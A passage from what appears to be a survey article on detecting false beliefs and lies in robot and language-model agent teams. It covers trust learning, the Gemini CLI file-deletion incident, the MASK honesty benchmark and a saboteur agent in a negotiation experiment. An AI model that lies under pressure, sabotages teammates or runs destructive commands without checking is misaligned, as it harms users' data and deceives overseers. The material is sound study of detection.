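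- Drones a and b disagree about whether part of the map is blocked.

Let M_ab be the total size of the failed checks between a and b, with errors of up to about one unit counting for little. The team gives each drone b a trust value t_b between 0 and 1 by minimising

Σ M_ab t_a t_b + 7 Σ (1 − t_b)²

where the first sum runs over all pairs of drones. It makes trusting two drones that contradict each other costly. The second sum makes distrust costly, so the team does not simply distrust everyone.

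Holding the other trust values fixed and setting the derivative to zero gives t_b = 1 − S_b/14, where S_b is the sum of drone b's contradictions with the other drones, each weighted by the other drone's trust. A drone loses all trust if S_b reaches 14. Contradictions with a distrusted drone add little to S_b, so the healthy drones lose hardly any trust by contradicting the attacker.

The team uses the trust values to weight each drone's map, and the three most trusted drones carry the baton. Sulc ran 100 rounds:

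| Method | Share of relays that succeeded |
|---|---|
| believe every drone | 0.02 |
| drop the drone with the most failed checks | 0.34 |
| use the three drones with the fewest failed checks | 0.86 |
| learned trust | 0.99 |
| know every drone's role and the terrain in advance | 1.00 |

Dropping the worst drone removed the attacker in 98 per cent of the rounds. But the team then trusted the inaccurate drone completely, and handovers failed because it missed the meeting points. With learned trust, the attacker's final trust value averaged 0.01, and the healthy drones' values never fell below 0.74. The inaccurate drone's median was 0.53, so the team still gave its map some weight, but it usually did not carry the baton.

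Most of the gain over dropping one drone came from dropping two. Simple ranking also drops two, but it still gives the inaccurate drone's map full weight, which learned trust avoids. Sulc chose the tolerance for small errors and the weight of 7 on the same random seed that produced the figure of 0.99, so that figure may be somewhat optimistic.

Calling a drone's own sightings knowledge is also questionable, because the inaccurate drone's sightings are wrong by 0.7 units, so what it "knows" can be false. "Beliefs relative to the drone's own correctness" would be more accurate. A failed check shows only that at least one of the two drones is wrong, so M_ab counts equally against both, and the trust calculation does not depend on the label.

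### Several liars

The trust calculation assumes a single attacker. Suppose the team splits into two groups whose members agree with each other and strongly contradict everyone in the other group. The loss is then lowest when the team distrusts the smaller group, whichever group's reports are true. Three attackers sending matching false reports would therefore make the team distrust two healthy drones.

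Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems*, tested simulated teams with several attackers that could support one another's false reports. Their program, NeST-Bayes, also looks for agreements and contradictions between robots, but a neural network learns how to combine them. They trained the network on 10,000 simulated scenarios with labels showing which robots were honest, whereas Sulc's drones have no such labels. They compared NeST-Bayes with a method that counts agreements and contradictions. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of trusted robots that were honest, and the second is the percentage of honest robots that the method trusted.

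| Attackers | Trust everyone | Count the evidence | NeST-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a minority that lies at random | 85 / 100 | 93 / 79 | 99 / 96 |
| a minority that avoids contradictions | 85 / 100 | 89 / 87 | 87 / 93 |
| 40 to 50 per cent of the team | 62 / 100 | 74 / 49 | 89 / 86 |

The learned method helped most when there were many attackers. It did little to identify attackers that chose lies their neighbours already seemed to support. Even against these attackers, 97 per cent of the objects it accepted were real, compared with 88 per cent when the team trusted everyone. As with the f+1 rule, a team can reject a false report without finding out who is lying.

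Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* that methods that judge only the content of messages need the attackers to be a minority. They add evidence from outside the messages. In their main experiment, which uses real robots, each robot checks the radio signal carrying a message for signs that one sender is posing as several. Each measurement only has to be better than chance. The robot accepts a sender once it has enough measurements to keep the risk of ever accepting a false sender below a chosen limit.

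Five honest robots had to agree on a direction while three malicious robots posed as nine senders. In 35 trials with the limit at 5 per cent, the honest robots never accepted a malicious sender and always agreed on a direction within the range of their starting directions. They needed about 40 measurements per sender to accept all the honest ones. With an earlier method, in which they trusted senders from the start, they accepted an average of 70 malicious messages per trial and always ended outside that range.

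This solves a different problem from the stuck camera. A robot whose camera sticks on shelf 7 still sends a genuine radio signal, so its false reports would pass the check.

### What the logic adds to simpler methods

Sulc names a simpler method that does as well, or nearly as well, for each of six case studies, including one with language models that review code. In an earlier experiment by Sulc and Naddour, six language-model agents negotiated a budget, and one of them was a saboteur that drifted politely from its position. The full method identified the saboteur in 12 of 15 runs, while a language model that read the same transcript identified it in 3. But the component that scored each statement for agreement or contradiction, used on its own, identified it in 13. Sulc and Naddour therefore credit the improvement to that component and not to the modal logic.

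The logic provides a relation that people can inspect and question. In the warehouse, they can use the same matrix to find which shelves a robot sees, what one robot knows about another's knowledge, and where T fails. For a single rule about accessible worlds, adding up the violations would give the same perfect solutions as using □. The operators matter more when the program nests them or uses their results in further reasoning.

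### The need to list every world

All the operators run over a list of worlds, and the list grows quickly. Sixteen shelves with eight boxes have 12,870 placements, and eighteen shelves with nine boxes have 48,620. In a separate test with 20,000 worlds, Sulc and Naddour's metric form used 10.7 gigabytes of memory, and they estimate that a 16-gigabyte graphics card would run out of memory at about 25,000 worlds. By that estimate, the eighteen-shelf warehouse would be too large. Adding each camera's state to the worlds would make the list even longer.

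*Continuous Modal Logical Neural Networks* (Sulc, 2026) replaces the list of accessible worlds with simulation. The program generates many random paths from a starting state, and the states along them serve as the accessible worlds. The paths start from the true state for knowledge and from the state the agent thinks it is in for belief. Because the number of paths is limited, they may miss a rare disaster.

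In a simulated team of five rovers, rover 3 has a failed sensor and believes that a dangerous chasm is safe. The program raises an alarm when this belief scores above 0.8 and the team's estimate of a possible collision scores above 0.3. The alarm came on in the first round of training and stayed on. But in a more precise final evaluation with 256 paths, the belief scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold. Sulc also measured the distance between rover 3's belief and the truth, and it settled at 0.39.

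Axiom T fails for rover 3 because Sulc started the rover's belief paths from a false state. The program therefore measures the effects of a fault already built into the model. In the warehouse, nobody entered robot 3's fault into the program, and the low score for T came from the robot's reports.

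## False beliefs in teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a task, chooses an action such as running a command, reads the result and chooses again. Its local state consists of its *context* (the text and images the model currently has as input) and any notes the program keeps as memory. Its sensors are the images it receives and the tools whose output enters the context. Agents in a team send one another text, so one agent's report becomes part of another's local state.

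The knowledge operator K applies to a language-model agent as before. The agent knows that a file exists if the file exists in every case that the modeller allows and that could have produced the same context. Fagin and colleagues extended this external notion of knowledge to wires, and it does not require the agent to have a mind. Belief is harder to attribute because no designer has specified which cases the model treats as plausible, so an observer has to infer its beliefs from what it says and does.

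### Whether language models have beliefs

The main argument for ascribing beliefs to language models is that doing so predicts their behaviour. According to a view called interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions are roughly what one would expect from a rational agent that had them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this view into a test:

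1. Give a model 500 cases in each of three areas. It has to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment will give the higher result.
2. Ask 16 questions about each case. Three ask how likely something is, and thirteen ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.
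3. Fit a statistical model in which a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, accounts for all the answers about a case.
4. For new cases, estimate z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

For each yes-or-no decision j, they assume that

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). A higher degree of belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely. The wording of the question can change only the threshold and how sharply the answers switch there.

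For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

A common objection to ascribing beliefs to language models is that they contradict themselves when the wording changes. Smolin and Wilder tested this with differently worded decisions that should have the same threshold. For example, a model should act only when the probability is above one third if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and it should accept a bet that wins two points or loses one under the same condition. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet, but the strongest model they examined largely did not. People are also inconsistent in such ways, and we still ascribe beliefs to them.

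Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their z is also weaker than the operator B, which stands for certainty. A model that gives kidney disease a probability of 60 per cent has no belief about it in the sense of B. The test also does not show that a model believes everything that follows from its beliefs, as axiom K requires.

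In a team, it makes sense to ascribe beliefs to each running copy of a model and its context. Two copies of the same model can hold different beliefs about the same patient, much as two robots with identical software can have different logs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a patient's case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them.

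Ascribing a false belief to an agent helps in finding faults if the belief explains what the agent did next. A well-known case of lost files is an example.

### A folder that may never have existed

Gemini CLI is a Google tool that lets a language model run commands on a user's computer. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new one. The agent replied that it could not rename a folder from inside it and proposed creating the new folder and moving the files there.

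WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's analysis of what followed:

| The agent's action | What it believed afterwards | What happened, according to Gupta |
|---|---|---|
| It ran `mkdir` to create the folder | The folder exists | The command failed |
| It ran `move` on the files | The files are in the new folder | Windows gave each file the same new name, so each overwrote the one before |
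| It tried to bring the files back | The files are there to bring back | Only the last file was left |

On this account, the agent falsely believed from the first step that the folder existed, and this one belief explains all its later actions, which would have made sense if the folder had existed. In the framework of Kuznets and colleagues, the agent recorded an action it had not taken.

Commenters in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage disputed the details. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name. Another noted that the overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but the command output showed none. A third thought the `move` command would have created the missing folder. If the folder did exist, the false belief began one step later and was about where the files were.

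What the agent could read after running `mkdir` also matters. According to Slashdot, the agent later wrote that the command "likely failed silently". If so, its context was the same as after a success, and it could not tell from that context whether the folder existed. If the output did contain an error, the agent had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Better error messages would help only in the first case, which is also the only one that the logic of perfect reasoners describes.

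WinBuzzer reports that the agent never did a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the result of a change before relying on it. Here, listing the parent folder would have shown whether the new folder existed. The agent needed to check before running `move`, because that command could destroy data.

The agent may not have been able to do this check. The new folder was meant to be outside the project folder, and the agent repeatedly said it could see only files inside the project. It could still have used a safer command. A commenter showed that if the destination ends in a backslash and the folder does not exist, Windows reports an error and moves nothing. The command then succeeds only if the folder exists, whatever the agent believes. Backups or version control would have made the mistake reversible.

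### Images as unreliable sensors

An agent can misread an accurate result from a tool, and this happens especially often with images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four similar ones. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four questions in a group correctly four times each for only 86 per cent of the groups.

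About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with symbols. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the model Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its reliability rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision questions. When a model has misread an image, further reasoning mostly produces more conclusions that depend on the mistake.

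Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these figures do not give the error rate for ordinary images. Across the models, about half the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking the same model again can expose errors on the questions it sometimes gets right, but not on those it always fails.

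A different model may also make the same mistake. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three together accounted for 11. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions in each of three runs. No vote among those eight could have produced the right answer to these questions.

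The f+1 rule should therefore be applied as cautiously to language models as to aircraft sensors that went through the same wash. Two agents that look at the same screenshot can make the same mistake, because they share that input and probably much of their training. An agent that reads the same information from a file listing or a database has a more independent source.

The answers also do not reliably warn of the error. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to examine failed cases, and it found doubts or alternatives in 39 per cent of those from Anthropic's models, 14 per cent from Google's and 7 per cent from OpenAI's. The researchers did not measure how often the models express doubt when they are right, so it is unclear whether another agent could use such doubts to detect errors.

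### Whether a model can keep a belief apart from the facts

An agent that coordinates a team needs to track its teammates' beliefs, including false ones. If a tester wrongly believes that a program works, the coordinator has to represent both that belief and the fact that the program doesn't work, or it cannot explain why the tester approved the program.

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) examined whether language models can distinguish belief from knowledge and fact. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. In one task, a user states "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, even if X is false.

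All the models did worse when X was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 64.4 per cent, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90 to 14.4 per cent. The most recent models were still more than 90 per cent reliable at judging whether a statement was true, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify…*. The earlier version of the study also found that models did better with beliefs ascribed to a third person (80.7 per cent) than with the user's own (54.4 per cent), which is encouraging for an agent that has to track its teammates. But it found that models lacked a robust grasp of axiom T, the rule that what someone knows must be true.

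Nguyen and Salim (2026) investigated the cause in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave the first-person task to ten models with downloadable weights, replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions. Accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true statements than on false ones with "I believe" and 50 points higher with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt". The five largest models did well on false statements with "I am 80% confident", but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points with "I am 100% confident".

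The models' written reasoning suggests that, when the user asked about B(X), they often answered about X instead. In 43 per cent of sampled responses, the model mainly checked whether X was true. When X was false, these responses were right only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the rest.

Nguyen and Salim then varied the instructions, which tests the explanation more directly. The table gives the average accuracy on false statements:

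| Expression | No extra instruction | Must check the facts | Must not check the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |

A single instruction removed much of the weakness, so these models can report a false belief but tend to check the fact instead. They had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models. The failures of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are therefore poor evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Larger models may do better. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that Trott and colleagues tested 41 models with downloadable weights and found that the larger ones were more sensitive to what a character in a story knows.

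A team could ask separately what the tester believes about the program and whether the program works. It should not simply forbid its agents to check facts, because then nobody would correct the tester's mistake.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a team fails, its log may contain hundreds of messages, and the mistake that caused the failure may be far from the end. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark called Who&When from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent in each log and the decisive error, which is the earliest step where a correct action would have led to success. The best automatic method they tested, using models from early 2025, identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

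This definition of responsibility differs from Reiter's diagnosis, which identifies parts whose faults would explain the observations. Responsibility here depends on what would have happened if one action had been different, which cannot be determined from the log alone. If the Gemini agent had no permission to create the new folder, no `mkdir` command would have worked, and the decisive error was running `move` without checking. If it had permission, the error may have been in the first command.

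The agent's own explanation of a failure is not reliable either. Gemini's apology attributed the failure to the `mkdir` command, but the agent wrote it afterwards, from the text in its context. Commenters in the Hacker News discussion disagreed about whether such explanations are worth asking for. Some expected the model to invent something plausible, while others pointed out that a model can read a long log much faster than a person and may find the misunderstanding, which a person can then verify.

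Identifying the agent is only part of the diagnosis, because the repair depends on what kind of failure it was. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, published a list of 14 failure types called MAST. They grouped the types into problems with the system's design, with coordination between agents and with checking the result. Only some of the types involve a false belief:

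| Failure type in MAST | Does it involve a false belief? |
|---|---|
| Incorrect verification | Yes, if the agent concludes that a bad result is good |
| Premature termination | Often, if the agent thinks that the task is finished |
| Loss of conversation history | It can cause one, because the agent may go back to outdated information |
| No or incomplete verification | Not by itself, but an existing false belief goes unnoticed |
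| Information withholding | Not in the agent that withholds it, but perhaps in its teammates |
| Ignoring another agent's input | Not necessarily, but the agent may miss a correction |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | No, because the agent does something other than what it concluded |

An agent whose actions do not match its reasoning may still have accurate beliefs, in which case giving it more evidence would not help. Gupta's account of the lost files includes both a false belief and a missing check. Adding the check would probably have been easier than preventing every false belief about folders.

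### Honest errors and lies

A false report may also contradict what the agent believes. The earlier formulas distinguish mistaken senders from insincere ones, but applying them requires a way to find out what a model believes without relying on what it reports.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this by asking about the same fact under different conditions. In one conversation, the model has a reason to say something false, such as an instruction to protect a company's reputation. In others, it gets neutral questions with no such pressure, and they take its answers as its belief. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, they treat the model as having no settled belief. Otherwise there are four possible results:

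| Belief under neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| true | same as the belief | honest and accurate |
| false | same as the belief | honest error |
| true | contradicts the belief | lie |
| false | contradicts the belief | lie that happens to be true |

A test that measures only accuracy would accept both the first result and the last, just as an inspector who checks only one shelf, which happens to be full, would accept a camera stuck on an image of a full shelf. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

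The method assumes that models have beliefs that questions can reveal, and Smolin and Wilder offer some support for this. For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers together. For weak models, it was a much poorer measure.

Two copies of a model that reason differently can reach different beliefs, so a contradiction between conversations is not always a lie. A better test of whether an agent in a team is lying would be to copy its whole context just before it reports, ask the copy a neutral question several times, and compare the answers with the report. Even then, the question could change how the model interprets the situation.

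Honest errors and deception need different remedies. An agent that approves a broken program because its test results are old will probably report correctly once it has new ones. New results would not help if the agent already knows about the failure and is hiding it. The designers would have to change whatever rewards or instructs it to do so, and until then other agents should check its reports against the original evidence. Punishing honest errors as if they were lies could give agents a reason to conceal them.

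### A code-review team with a stale tester

Sulc built a team that decides whether to merge (accept) proposed changes to computer programs. The team includes an honest reviewer with out-of-date evidence. The 328 changes come from 164 functions, each with a correct version and a version containing one of six types of bug.

The cheapest of the seventeen reviewers is a test program that runs the examples in each function's description. The other sixteen are language models, seven run locally and nine in the cloud. One local model, the *tester*, also receives the test results for the change under review. Another copy of the same model, the *stale tester*, always receives the results for the correct version. A correct version always passes the tests, so the stale tester's evidence is stuck at "pass", just as the camera was stuck at "occupied".

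For each reviewer, the program learns a relation between the truth about a change and the reports that the reviewer might give, using the method that learned the robots' arrows in the warehouse. The possible worlds are seven hypotheses, that the change is correct or that it has one of the six types of bug. The team then decides in steps:

1. Start with all seven hypotheses and ask the cheapest reviewer.
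2. Remove every hypothesis under which, according to the learned relation, the reviewer would not give this report. If this would remove them all, set the report aside.
3. If only "correct" remains, merge the change. If only bugs remain, reject it.
4. Otherwise, ask the next reviewer. If the last reviewer leaves the matter open, reject the change.

Step 3 applies □ to the remaining hypotheses, once for "correct" and once for "has a bug".

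A failed test leads to immediate rejection, which settles 44 per cent of the changes. Approval never settles a change, whether it comes from the stale tester or the one with current results, because both also approve buggy changes of almost every type. The relation therefore shows that neither approval is strong evidence, but not that one tester's results are old. To find that out, someone would have to compare the test results the reviewers received.

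On functions that were not in the training data, the team did worse than two simpler methods:

| Method | Share of correct decisions | Reviewers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Modal rule | 0.867 | as few as possible, cheapest first |
| Merge whenever the tests pass | 0.936 | the test program only |
| Logistic regression on all reports | 0.985 | all seventeen |

The second figure follows from the test program's results. The program passes all 164 correct versions, catches 143 of the 164 bugs and misses the other 21, so it classifies 307 of the 328 changes correctly.

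The modal rule makes the opposite mistake. The learning program keeps a link between a hypothesis and a report only if the reviewer gives that report in at least about 10 per cent of cases where the hypothesis is true. The program therefore treats a reviewer that raises false alarms on 9 per cent of correct changes as one that never does. A single false alarm from that reviewer then permanently rules out "correct", however many better reviewers would have approved the change. The robot that assigned zero probability to a stuck camera had the same problem.

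Sulc says this is the only cause of the rule's mistakes. If so, the rule wrongly rejects about 44 correct changes, and merging a bug would have to be more than about twice as bad as rejecting a correct change for the rule to be better than relying on the tests. Logistic regression avoids the problem by giving each report a weight, so a weak warning lowers the probability that the change is correct without reducing it to zero.

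The modal rule lets the team stop early, because no later report can change a decision once the rule has reached it. Consulting all seventeen reviewers under the same rule gave identical decisions at 190 times the cloud cost. The relations also show which bugs a reviewer tends to miss. Sulc suggests keeping the numerical strengths where accuracy matters most, or using the modal rule only to decide whom to ask next.

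### Diagnostic agents with logical rules

Logic can also restrict what a language model may conclude. Sulc and Hellert (2025), in *Agentic System with Modal Logic for Autonomous Diagnostics*, used it this way in a team that diagnoses faults in a simulated particle accelerator. Each agent has a Kripke model whose worlds are possible states of the machine, such as normal operation or a cooling fault. When a sensor reading looks wrong, the team proceeds as follows:

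1. A monitoring agent asks a language model which subsystem is at fault. The model must choose from a fixed list.
2. Ordinary code turns the answer into a logical statement, such as "cooling fault reported".
3. A reasoning agent combines the reports, and its language model proposes a cause.
4. The agent tests the proposal against rules written by experts and rejects it if the two contradict each other.
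5. Another agent, which stores the machine's layout, confirms that the parts in question are physically connected.

The team found the right cause in all three test scenarios. In the first, a stuck cooling valve made another part overheat. In the second, a failing klystron, which amplifies radio-frequency power, caused that power to drop. The third repeated the klystron failure and added an unrelated vacuum fault to mislead the team.

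The third scenario was easier than it sounds. The vacuum fault was too small for its monitoring agent to report, so the reasoning agent never had to reject it. Sulc and Hellert argue that a rule would have protected the team anyway:

□(vacuum fault reported → ¬◇ radio-frequency fault is the root cause)

But this formula rules out radio-frequency faults as the cause, not vacuum faults. If a klystron failure counts as a radio-frequency fault, a reported vacuum fault would have led the team to reject the correct diagnosis.

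The rule for the second scenario is also weaker than intended. It requires a report of a radio-frequency power fault whenever there is a report of a klystron fault. Both reports are present whichever fault caused the other, so the rule does not reject the reversed theory that the power drop damaged the klystron, although Sulc and Hellert expect it to. To express the direction of cause and effect, the logic would need separate statements about causes or about which fault came first.

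Under a third rule, reports of a cooling fault and a klystron fault cannot both be true. The rule is meant to stop the language model from confusing the two faults, but it also excludes the case where both parts have failed.

Even correct rules can exclude only hypotheses that contradict them. The Gemini agent believed that its new folder existed, which was consistent with every general rule about files and folders. Only looking for the folder could have shown that the belief was false.
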